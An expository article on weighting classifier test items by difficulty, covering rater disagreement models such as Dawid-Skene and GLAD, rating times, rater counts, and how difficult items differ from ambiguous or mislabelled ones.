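Most datasets have far fewer than ten raters per item. Suppose an item has two possible labels and each rater independently picks the right one with probability 0.7. Three raters are unanimous with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. Their majority is wrong if at most one rater is right, which happens with probability 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 22%.

| Raters | Unanimous | Majority wrong | Standard error of the share who are right |
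|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 22% | 26 points |
| 5 | 17% | 16% | 20 points |
| 11 | 2% | 8% | 14 points |

Three votes on two labels can produce only two difficulty levels, unanimous and split. If raters are right 95% of the time on the 80 easy items in the earlier test and 70% of the time on the 20 hard ones, they will split on about 13 hard items and 11 easy ones on average. Nearly half of the items that get the extra weight are therefore easy, and about 7 of the 20 hard items do not get it.

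If split items count three times as much as unanimous ones, the hard items end up with 31% of total weight instead of the intended 43%. Classifier B's expected lead over A drops from 6.4 points to 2.4, assuming the reference labels are right and each classifier's results depend only on whether an item is really easy or hard.

Weighting by disagreement creates a further problem if the reference labels come from the same three votes, because it puts the most weight on the least reliable labels. In a two-to-one split, one vote on each side cancels out, so the majority is no more reliable than a single rater. The majority is wrong on 30% of hard items where the raters split, compared with 7% of hard items where they are unanimous. In this example, a classifier that always gave the true answer would score about 95% on plain accuracy and 91% on the weighted score.

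When the panel is small, majority share also makes items look easier than they are. Three raters can't split evenly, so an item on which the population divides 50–50 gets an average majority share of 0.75. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, because it averages 0.5 for such an item whatever the panel size, although any single estimate from three raters is still very noisy.

### Separating hard items from weak raters

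More votes reduce the noise, but they don't show whether the item or its raters caused a split. Crowd workers usually label only part of a dataset, so an easy item labelled by two careless workers can get the same votes as a hard item labelled by three careful ones.

A rater's record on other items can help tell these cases apart. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. In its example, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses these data.

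The model gives each rater a table of probabilities. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the chance that rater j answers l when the true category is k, so the table can show, for example, that a doctor often mistakes category 2 for category 3 but rarely the reverse. The model also has a frequency πₖ for each true category. It assumes that raters err independently of one another once the true category is fixed. The estimation then alternates between two steps, starting from a rough guess such as the vote shares:

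1. Treat the current probabilities for each item's true category as if they were fractional counts, and use them to estimate the category frequencies and every rater's table.
2. Use those estimates to update the probabilities for each item. The probability of category k is proportional to πₖ·θ₁(k, y₁)·θ₂(k, y₂)·…, where y₁, y₂ and so on are the answers the raters gave.

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation, or EM.

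The label the model finds most probable can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first says "yes" and the others say "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty. It assumes that all items in the same true category are equally hard, and for each item it estimates only how certain the label is. Certainty is a poor substitute for difficulty because it grows with the number of votes. If fifty raters who are each right 70% of the time split 35 to 15 on an item, the model gives the majority label a probability close to 1. A weight based on that probability would treat the item as easy, even though 30% of the raters got it wrong.

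### GLAD: a model with both skill and difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model for two labels that they call GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". The probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the rater's ability and 1/βⱼ is the item's difficulty, where βⱼ is always positive. A rater with an ability of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong answer. As difficulty rises, βⱼ approaches zero and every rater's chance of being right approaches 50%. For example, a rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 and 62% of the time on one with β = 0.25. For a rater with α = 1, those figures are 73% and 56%.

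GLAD also uses EM:

1. Start with provisional values for every α and β.
2. For each item, calculate the probability of each label from the votes, using the current abilities and difficulty.
3. Adjust all the α and β values to make the observed votes as probable as possible, given the label probabilities from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Whitehill and colleagues also assume in advance that most abilities are positive and that extreme values are rare. Without some such assumption, the votes could not show whether raters were mostly right or mostly wrong, because reversing every true label and the sign of every ability would fit the votes equally well.

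If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the log odds between them on item j are βⱼ times the difference between the total ability of the raters who chose one label and that of the raters who chose the other. Since βⱼ is positive, an item's difficulty affects how probable the leading label is but never which label leads. Difficulty improves the labels indirectly, through better estimates of ability, because a mistake on a hard item lowers a rater's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

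A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows how large that indirect effect can be. It used 50 raters and 1,000 items, half of them hard. Every rater was right on all the easy items, while good raters were right on 95% of the hard items and bad raters on 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues report 25 good raters for every bad one, but the majority vote of such a panel would almost never be wrong. The error rates fit the reverse ratio, about two good raters and 48 bad ones.

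Under the odds formula, a good rater's vote on the hard items should count about 18 times as much as a bad rater's. A model that ignores difficulty averages each rater's accuracy over all items, which gives 97.5% for good raters and 77% for bad ones, so it weights the good rater's vote only about three times as much.

The gain on real data was smaller. About 20 crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were spontaneous or social, a distinction that is difficult even for trained experts. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Labeling every smile "social" would have matched the experts on 64%.

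These comparisons test the labels, but difficulty weighting needs good difficulty estimates. Whitehill and colleagues tested the difficulty estimates only on simulated votes generated by GLAD, where the estimates got closer to the true values as the number of raters grew from 4 to 20. If an item has three votes, its β depends on those three votes and on the assumption made in advance, however well the model estimates the raters' ability.

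GLAD also can't represent an item that misleads capable people. It gives any rater with positive ability a better than even chance of being right, so if nine good raters in ten make the same mistake, the model will treat their answer as correct and estimate that the item is fairly easy. Expert labels for some items can correct this, and they also help when much of the crowd is unreliable. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi simulated crowds with a growing share of bad raters and found that the accuracy of GLAD, Dawid and Skene's model and three other methods fell steeply once that share was high enough.

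*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's approach with three parameters per item: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. Each parameter makes the model more realistic but must be estimated from the same votes.

### CIFAR-10H: fifty raters per image

Very few public datasets have enough votes per item to estimate each item's difficulty well. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced the best known, CIFAR-10H. It contains 511,400 human judgments, about 50 for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The images have such low resolution that people make enough mistakes to help estimate difficulty. On sharp photographs of clearly distinct objects, people make so few mistakes that a modest number of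 votes provides little information about difficulty.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that each rater labelled 200 images, 20 from each category, with no time limit. The organisers removed anyone who scored below 75% on images that were easy to recognise. The difficulty scores therefore reflect how attentive people perform without time pressure, and carelessness affects the scores less than it would if no raters had been removed. Because every rater labelled 200 images, researchers can also estimate the raters' skill and the images' difficulty together.

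With 50 votes, the standard error of a 70% share is 6.5 points. Fifty votes are therefore enough to separate an item that 70% of people get right from one that 95% get right, but not to separate 70% reliably from 80%. The fourth measure can also go wrong when the original label is wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a few CIFAR-10 images whose original label contradicts the human votes, and concluded that the label was a mistake. Scored by how often votes match that label, such images look extremely hard even if nearly everyone recognised them.

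### More items or more raters

Most projects can't afford fifty raters for every item. With a fixed number of labels to collect, a researcher can have many items with few raters each or fewer items with many raters each. Researchers usually choose three to five raters per item. According to *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), that number comes from research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation.

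One study simulated the choice between more items and more raters per item, using vote patterns from five real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments and of chatbot safety. It compared a simulated model that answered exactly as the human population would with one that was slightly worse, and looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably tell them apart. When the models were scored by accuracy against the majority vote, one or two raters per item usually worked best. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with 2,500 items and one rater each, but only 41% of the time with 25 items and 100 raters each.

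The result reversed when the score compared the full spread of the model's answers with that of human answers. For the toxic comments, the smallest sufficient budget was then 1,000 labels, with 120 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work as showing that one, three or five raters per item are often too few. That is fair for scores based on the spread of answers, but for accuracy the same simulations mostly favour a single rater.

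For ratings on a scale, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to tell two models apart by their average distance from the mean human rating. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding raters.

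Both studies treat every vote as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, because one person's habits affect every item they label. In the toxicity data, the same small group of people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those groups together, the number of labels needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In the chatbot safety data, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, keeping track of the raters raised the best number of labels per item from 40 to 100 for one of the scores based on the spread of answers.

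*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. It also finds that more items are needed when each item has few labels or when only two labels are possible.

All of this work is about how to tell two models apart. None of it measures how well the votes identify hard items, which difficulty weighting also requires. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard items, three raters split on 63% of the hard items and 14% of the easy ones. With ten raters, counting an item as hard when at least two dissent correctly identifies 85% of the hard items and mislabels 9% of the easy ones. But at ten labels per item, 300 labels cover 30 items instead of 100, which makes the standard error of a plain accuracy score about 1.8 times as large.

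One compromise, suggested by Whitehill and colleagues, is to collect more labels on uncertain images and stop early on easy ones. In the example, that could mean three raters for all 100 items and seven more for the 24 or so on which the first three disagree, for a total of about 470 labels instead of 1,000. But the 7 hard items on which the first three raters happened to agree would get no more labels.

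### Hard items that never reach the test set

Some dataset builders keep only the items on which raters quickly agree. This is reasonable for training data. Räbiger and colleagues found that classifiers trained on easy tweets did up to 6% better, and suggest screening out difficult documents to save labelling time. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* notes that other image collections are more carefully curated than CIFAR-10, with each picture chosen as a good example of its category.

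In a test set, the same filter removes most of the items that difficulty weighting is meant to emphasise. If the builder of the 100-item test keeps only items on which three raters are unanimous, about 69 easy items and 7 hard ones survive, and the share of hard items drops from 20% to 10%. A's expected lead over B on plain accuracy grows from one point to more than four. Weighting by agreement can't undo this, because the raters were unanimous on every remaining item, so all of them get the same weight.

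## Estimating difficulty from how long raters take

If three raters all label a photograph "umbrella", their votes are the same whether they recognised it at once or studied it for half a minute. Rating times can therefore show differences in difficulty that votes do not, even among items kept by a filter because the raters were unanimous. But "time" refers to several different quantities in published difficulty scores.

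Response time runs from when an item appears until the rater answers, so the rater controls it. Viewing time is how long the experimenter keeps the item visible, and raters can usually think for as long as they like after it disappears. Annotation time is all the time a person spends on an item, which may include reading instructions, drawing outlines and checking the result. It can depend more on the task than on the item. For example, Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues point out in *How hard can it be?* that a tree may be very easy to find in a picture but very hard to trace.

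### Why hard decisions take longer

In *What takes the brain so long* (2020), people tried to recognise photograph fragments so small that cropping them further would make them unrecognisable. They needed far longer than the 50 milliseconds that was enough for whole objects. The paper suggests explaining such times, for choices between two answers, with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s.

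In this model, a rater keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Each moment adds a little evidence, which on average favours the right label, plus random noise. The rater answers "right" when the total reaches a threshold a, or "wrong" when it reaches −a. The average evidence gained per second is the drift, v, which is high for clear items and low for hard ones. If the noise that builds up over one second has a standard deviation of 1, then

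probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. A measured response time also includes the time needed to see the item and press a key. The table gives decision times for two invented raters.

| Rater | Easy item (v = 2) | Hard item (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty (a = 1) | 98% right, 0.5 s | 73% right, 0.9 s |
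| Careful (a = 2) | 99.97% right, 1.0 s | 88% right, 3.0 s |

Both raters are slower and less accurate on the hard item, which is why time can be used to estimate difficulty. But raters can also choose their own threshold for how much evidence they need before answering. The careful rater waits for twice as much evidence as the hasty one, which raises accuracy on the hard item from 73% to 88% but takes more than three times as long. The hasty rater spends about as long on the hard item as the careful rater spends on the easy one, so you can't tell from a time of one second whether the item was easy or hard.

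### Response times in a search task

Ionescu and colleagues measured response times for 11,540 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object. A crowd worker read a question such as "Is there a cat in the next image?", clicked to see the photograph, and clicked again after deciding. The photograph then disappeared, so workers could not keep looking after the timing ended. Each photograph had one question whose answer was yes and one whose answer was no, and three people answered each question. In total, 736 workers, each with an accuracy above 90%, gave 69,240 answers.

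They discarded response times over 20 seconds. They then standardised the rest by subtracting each worker's mean and dividing by that worker's standard deviation, so that habitually slow workers would not make their photographs look hard. They also removed workers with fewer than three answers, and those with fewer than ten answers who averaged more than ten seconds. A photograph's score was the geometric mean of its remaining times, plus a penalty if anyone had answered wrongly.

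The researchers compared the times of 58 workers who had all seen the same 56 images to check whether people are slow on the same photographs. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between one worker's times and the average of all 58 ranged from 0.18 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.562. At that mean, a worker put about 78% of image pairs in the same order as the group. The other photographs have at most six recorded times each, so their scores are less reliable than an average over 58 people.

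These times measure how hard a picture is to search, which only partly reflects how hard it is to classify. Photographs tended to take longer if they contained more objects (a tau of 0.32) or more kinds of object (0.33), and less time if the objects filled more of the frame (−0.28). A crowded kitchen takes a while to search even if every object in it is easy to name. If a classifier's job is to name one object in a cropped picture, weights based on search times would partly credit it for handling clutter that had been cropped out.

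### Minimum viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, controlled viewing time instead. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test collection of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. To remove clutter, they cropped each picture around one object from 50 categories. Viewers saw the picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern then replaced it to interrupt further visual processing, and viewers chose one of 50 names with no time limit.

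Seven people saw each picture at each exposure time, and no one was meant to see a picture twice. Mayo and colleagues discarded 229 pictures because of wrong labels, bad crops or repeat viewings. That left 200,382 judgments on 4,771 pictures, from 2,647 crowd workers.

A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half of viewers name the object correctly. With seven viewers, that takes four correct answers, so chance affects the result. If 60% of people would recognise a picture at 50 milliseconds, a group of seven has a 29% chance of giving fewer than four correct answers, and the picture would then get a longer minimum viewing time. The exposures also jump from 250 milliseconds to 10 seconds, so a picture that needs a third of a second gets the same value as one that needs eight seconds. Mayo and colleagues get a finer measure by counting the wrong answers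 across all 42 viewings of a picture.

By that count, ImageNet and ObjectNet both contain few hard pictures. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of performance on these benchmarks comes from pictures that are easy for people. ObjectNet is no harder for people than ImageNet, although its designers tried to make it more varied and models score lower on it. An older crowd experiment, in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), also suggests that most objects take little time to recognise. People's accuracy after 100 milliseconds was about 92% of their accuracy after two seconds.

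Mayo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory, where 12 people each saw 200 of the pictures. With 10 seconds to look, they were nearly 100% accurate, about 10 percentage points better than the crowd workers. This suggests that most hard pictures have a recognisable right answer and that some of the crowd's mistakes came from distraction. However, the 200 pictures were not chosen for difficulty, and only three people saw each one at each exposure. If one picture in ten was hard, only about 60 of the 10-second judgments were of hard pictures.

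Most of the models did much worse on pictures that people need longer to recognise. The table shows the accuracy of three of them on ObjectNet, in per cent.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 80.3 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| 50 ms | 79.7 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| 100 ms | 62.9 | 84.9 | 88.7 |
| 150 ms | 53.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| 250 ms | 44.8 | 58.6 | 78.2 |
| 10 s | 27.0 | 44.9 | 70.1 |

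In one collection, CLIP and ViT-L/16 score nearly the same on the easiest pictures, but CLIP leads by 25 points on the hardest. On the hardest ImageNet pictures, ViT-L/16 leads with 80.7% to CLIP's 72.3%. One likely reason is that Mayo and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 further on ImageNet pictures of the 50 categories. They did not do this for CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text. Giving hard pictures more weight would therefore favour CLIP on the first collection and ViT-L/16 on ImageNet.

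Mayo and colleagues report accuracy for each difficulty group instead of combining the groups into a weighted score. They still think hard pictures matter. *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2023) quotes Cummings as wanting models to recognise any image, "perhaps especially" one that is hard for a person. A table like this one serves that aim without anyone having to decide how much a hard picture should count.

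These results cover models available by 2023, and newer ones may do much better. The nearest comparison is *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), which used computer-generated objects turned to odd angles. People and models chose between two names for each object. People were right 98.9% of the time with unlimited viewing time, but did much worse when they saw a rotated object for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. The best conventional image network scored 70.1%, and the versions of GPT-4 and Claude tested also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, scored 97.7%. Nearly half of the rotated images were included because another network had got them wrong, which may have made the test harder for networks than for people. Even so, by 2024 at least one model could identify objects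 that people cannot reliably recognise at a glance.

### What else a long time can mean

Long items take longer to read, whether or not they are hard. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a system that asked people to compare or select items from sets of words. The number of words in the set predicted response time, and adding a measure of difficulty did not improve the prediction (p = 0.90). However, the measure was only how late a question came up in the system's training, so the result may mean that it was a poor guide to difficulty.

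People also speed up with practice. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people judged 15 pairs of social media posts, averaging 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the last. If everyone saw the pairs in the same order, the first would look more than twice as hard as the last based on response times, even if they were equally difficult.

Interruptions can badly distort the mean time. If nine raters take 4 seconds and a tenth answers the phone and takes 94, the mean is 13 seconds, while the geometric mean is 5.5 and the median is 4. Time is also a poor measure of an item's difficulty when the rater consults an AI tool.

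Viewing time avoids some of these problems but depends on the equipment. A typical screen refreshes 60 times a second, so an image shown for 17 milliseconds lasts one frame, and some slow monitors display that frame for about twice as long. On a fast monitor in the laboratory, accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half what crowd workers achieved at home.

Very quick answers are often guesses. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from generated ones and were right 54% of the time. Their quick answers were close to chance, and accuracy rose with the time taken. Mayo and colleagues found the opposite, that quick answers were more likely to be right. The drift-diffusion model allows for both patterns. If items vary widely in difficulty, most slow answers come from hard items and are less accurate. Slow answers are more accurate when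 raters vary widely in how careful they are, because most of them then come from careful raters. In that case, an item that happened to get careful raters would look hard because they took longer.

### Correcting for slow raters

The standard correction models the logarithm of the time, with one term for the item and one for the rater:

log tᵢⱼ = m + bᵢ + sⱼ + error

Here tᵢⱼ is the time rater j takes on item i, and m is the average of all the log times. The item's term, bᵢ, is high if the item takes longer than average, and the rater's term, sⱼ, is high if the rater is slow. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying times, so a slow rater takes, say, three times as long on every item, rather than a fixed number of seconds longer.

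Suppose two raters have labeled many of the same items, and one usually takes three times as long as the other. The faster rater then labels a new item in 4 seconds, and the slower one labels a different item in 6. The raw times make the second item look harder. Dividing the slower rater's time by three to adjust for pace gives 2 seconds, half the time for the first item.

Standardising each rater's times, as Ionescu and colleagues did, works if every rater gets a similar mix of items. If one rater gets mostly hard items, subtracting that rater's mean also removes some of the effect of difficulty on the times. The log-time model avoids this by estimating each rater's speed from items that several raters have labelled. It can't compare two groups of raters with no items in common unless a chain of other raters and items links them.

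A researcher can adjust rating times for practice and item length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* adjusts for each person's usual speed and for the logarithm of the item's position in the sequence. Adjusting for length is riskier because long items may be harder as well as slower to read, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the difficulty the researcher wants to measure.

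Taking logarithms also makes short times more influential. If an item usually takes 6 seconds, an accidental click after 0.3 seconds pulls its estimate down as strongly as a 120-second pause pushes it up. Researchers therefore need a lower limit on times as well as an upper one, or a rule that removes careless raters. The 90% accuracy requirement in *How hard can it be?* helps exclude careless raters, because someone guessing between yes and no would be right only half the time.

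The model also accounts for slow raters better than for careful ones. In the drift-diffusion example, the careful rater takes about twice as long as the hasty one on the easy item but 3.3 times as long on the hard one. One speed term per rater can't fit both ratios. If careful raters get many of the hard items, their extra caution will make those items look even harder. With about fifty raters per image, as in CIFAR-10H, such differences mostly average out, so the plain mean time that *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* takes from that dataset is fairly safe, though a mean over three raters would not be.

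### Annotation time in a current benchmark

In *Thinking in Structures*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use annotation time to sort the 1,000 questions of SSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning. Each question involves ordering parts of a structure such as a roof, bridge or staircase, for example from shortest to longest. People got 91.6% of the questions right, and the best of 31 models got 33.6%.

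The time is how long the annotator who wrote the question took to choose the parts, confirm their order and fill in the record. Questions that took less than 150 seconds count as easy, those that took 150 to 270 seconds as medium, and those that took longer as hard. A question also counts as hard if an independent reviewer got it wrong. This gives 515 easy, 319 medium and 74 hard questions.

Writing a question and answering it are different tasks. An annotator may spend four minutes finding parts that make a fair question, which someone else then answers in ten seconds. Yang and colleagues chose the measure for reasons such as obscured parts, which could slow down both people, but they would need solvers' times to show that questions that take longer to write also take longer to answer. The errors suggest that the levels don't capture all of the difficulty. An accuracy of 91.6% means about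 84 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so even if people missed all 74 hard questions, they would have missed at least ten others.

Another problem is that an upper time limit meant to exclude breaks may also exclude some of the hardest questions. Yang and colleagues leave out sessions longer than 390 seconds when they assign levels. Their three levels cover only 908 questions, which leaves 92 without one, probably because of this limit. The 20-second limit in *How hard can it be?* carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Checking for mouse or keyboard activity would help distinguish breaks from slow work.

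### Turning seconds into weights

Even an accurate time doesn't determine an item's weight. If researchers used minimum viewing time as the weight, a 10-second picture would count 588 times as much as a 17-millisecond one. A 10-second group containing only one picture in ten would account for more than 80% of the total weight.

Used directly as weights, the scores in *How hard can it be?* would have almost no effect. They average 3.08 for photographs with birds, the easiest category, and 3.64 for those with potted plants, the hardest, so a typical potted-plant photograph would count only 1.18 times as much as a typical bird photograph. That ratio is also arbitrary. Standardised times are negative for answers faster than the worker's average, so someone has to add a constant before they can serve as weights, and a different constant would give a different ratio.

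The log-time model at least gives meaningful ratios, since an item's term shows how many times as long raters take on it as on an average item. But someone using the classifier may have no reason to value an item twice as much because people take twice as long to label it.

### When time shows more than votes

Response time is most useful for items that nearly everyone gets right. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the easy item's drift from 2 to 4 raises the hasty rater's accuracy only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but cuts the decision time from 0.48 seconds to 0.25. Ten such raters would all be right 83% of the time on the first item and almost always on the second, so their votes usually wouldn't distinguish the two. The difference between the items' average times would be about twice its standard error, though in practice variation in how fast people press a key would make it harder to detect.

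Votes are more informative than decision times for the hardest items. If the hard item became impossible, the hasty rater's accuracy would fall from 73% to 50%, while the mean decision time would rise only from 0.92 to 1.0 seconds. Both measures can miss the difficulty of an item that misleads people, because raters may quickly agree on the wrong answer.

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.565 between median response time and the entropy of the votes on the CIFAR-10 test images, higher than the 0.323 between time and disagreement in Burleigh's marking test. It also reports that the processing time a neural network used on each image correlated with human response time at 0.299, and still at 0.260 among images that people labelled equally accurately. Human response times therefore contain some information about these images that the votes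 do not.

The clearest practical case is the experiment by Mayo and colleagues, in which people in the laboratory named almost every object correctly when they had 10 seconds to look. Their votes at that exposure could hardly have sorted the pictures by difficulty. With shorter exposures, people failed on some pictures and not others, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet ranged from 80% to 27% across the resulting groups. Minimum viewing time is still based on counting right and wrong answers, but under conditions where people make enough mistakes for the counts to differ.

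## Difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled: what disagreement can mean

Counting wrong answers, as Mayo and colleagues did, measures difficulty only if every item has a right answer and the reference label matches it. When raters disagree, either condition may fail. Three common reasons for disagreement are that an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and neither ambiguity nor mislabelling is a reason to give an item more weight.

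A hard item can still have a right answer. A brain scan may show a bleed so small, or so close in shade to the tissue around it, that some doctors miss it. Those doctors are wrong, because the patient is bleeding.

An ambiguous item has more than one defensible label. For example, one reader may find a remark hateful while another finds it rude but harmless, and no further fact about the remark would prove either wrong. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

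Finally, someone may make a mistake on an item that is neither hard nor ambiguous, for example by clicking the wrong button. If the mistake becomes the reference label, the item has a label error. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics question whose official solution confused three kinds of energy and gave a negative value to one that must be positive. Anyone who solved the problem correctly would have disagreed with the label.

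### Telling the causes apart

Suppose ten raters split seven to three on each of three items. The first is a scan on which every doctor has a 70% chance of noticing the bleed. The second is a remark that 70% of readers are sure is hateful and 30% are sure is not. The third is a clear photograph of a cat, but the rating form is so confusing that each rater clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. In all three cases, a randomly chosen rater gives the more common answer with probability 0.7, so the votes have the same distribution, and even a hundred raters' votes wouldn't reveal the cause. GLAD, which assumes that every item has one right label, would treat the remark as a hard item.

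Outside evidence can settle some cases. A later scan may confirm a bleed, a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, and a calculation can correct the answer to the physics question, but there is no equivalent test for the remark.

Another method is to ask the same raters again after they have forgotten their first answers. Let f be the probability that a rater gives an answer other than the one they would give most often. With two labels, a rater's two answers differ if exactly one of them is such a departure, so the share of changed answers is

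r = 2f(1 − f)

On the scan, f is 0.3 and raters change their answers 42% of the time. On the remark they never do. Gordon and colleagues use this relation in reverse, estimating f from the share of changed answers and then removing the unstable votes from the split. If a share p of the votes went to the less popular label, the share of raters who would normally choose that label is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

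They set negative results to zero. For a seven-to-three split, p is 0.3. If raters change 42% of their answers, p* is 0 and the whole split is noise. If they change 18%, f is 0.1 and p* is 0.25, so a quarter of the raters hold a stable minority view.

In *E-Waste-Bench*, two raters disagreed about a hardware photograph 26% of the time, but a single rater asked twice changed their answer only 16% of the time. If momentary doubt were the only cause of disagreement, the two rates should be about equal. The gap suggests that raters also differ in lasting ways, although some may have repeated a first answer they remembered.

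Asking raters the same question again cannot show whether a consistent answer is an opinion or an error. A doctor who has learned to read a harmless calcium deposit as blood will do so every time. Repeating the question also does not separate a hard scan from a badly presented picture of a cat, since answers to both are unstable. A new panel of careful raters with a better form would agree about the cat but still disagree about the scan.

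| Cause of the split | Same raters, asked again | Fresh, careful raters | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item with a right answer | Many change their answers | Still split | Can settle it |
| Ambiguous item | Most repeat their answers | Still split | Cannot settle it |
| Careless mistakes | Many change their answers | Agree | Can settle it |

Raters can also explain their labels. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) recommends publishing every rater's label along with details such as how long they took, and reports that flags for uncertainty were useful in evaluating models. Plank has also asked raters for written reasons. A doctor who writes that a bright spot could be blood or a vein is describing a hard item, while a reader who calls a remark insulting but not aimed at any group is using a narrower definition of hate. Plank still considers telling errors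 from hard cases an unsolved problem.

### Unreliable labels with large weights

The main objection to difficulty weighting is that the reference labels are likely to be least reliable on the hard items, which get the most weight. This extends the problem with three-vote panels to any method of obtaining the labels. In the test with 80 easy and 20 hard items, suppose 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones have a wrong reference label. On average, 1.6 easy items and 4 hard ones would then be mislabelled. When all items count equally, wrong labels carry 5.6% of the weight. When hard items count three times, they carry (1.6 + 12)/140, or 9.7%. A perfect classifier would therefore score 94.4% on plain accuracy and 90.3% on the weighted score. If hard items counted eight times, it would score 86%.

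Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between classifiers. Suppose there are two possible labels, the earlier results for A and B are their true accuracies, and label errors fall at random. B is truly 25 points better than A on hard items. But where the reference label is wrong, a classifier that makes a mistake is scored as correct. With 20% of hard items mislabelled, B's measured advantage on them is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 25, or 15 points. A's advantage on easy items barely shrinks, from 7.5 points to 7.2. When hard items count triple, B's overall lead falls from 6.4 points to 2.3. Hard items must now count more than 1.9 times as much as easy ones for B to lead, up from 1.2 times.

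If an audit has measured the share of wrong labels, e, a tester can correct for it. With two labels, a classifier with true accuracy t has a measured accuracy of

m = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

and therefore t = (m − e)/(1 − 2e). B's measured accuracy on the hard items is 59%, and the formula recovers the true 65%.

The correction fails when the classifier makes the same mistakes as the raters, which is likely if it learned from their labels. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) describes simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which raters overused one label. A classifier that overused the same label often got credit for matching their mistakes, so its accuracy looked too high. A classifier that copied every label error in the 80/20 test would score 100%, almost ten points above the perfect classifier's weighted score.

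### Audits of difficult items

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection*, had experts re-read 161 difficult brain scans from a set of 986. Two specialists had agreed on the labels for 600 scans from a Korean hospital, and three neuroradiologists had voted on the labels for the other 386, which came from a public Indian collection. The difficult scans were 70 Indian ones on which the neuroradiologists had not been unanimous and 91 Korean ones for which a detection program's output had been uncertain or had differed from the label.

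Six neurology experts with six to eighteen years of experience read all 161 scans and were unanimous on only 81. Their individual accuracy against the original labels ranged from 64% to 76%. They then discussed the cases where their opinions and the label did not all match, and changed a label if at least four of them voted to. They changed 48 labels, or 30%.

This is more than the 20% in the example, but it isn't the error rate for split votes, since some of the 48 scans were chosen because the program disagreed with the label, which is an efficient way to find wrong labels. The experts also decided by vote, without later scans or surgical findings, so some of the new labels may be wrong too. Nobody re-read the other 825 scans. Even if all of those labels are right, counting the 161 difficult scans three times would raise the share of the total weight given to scans with changed labels from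 4.9% to 11%.

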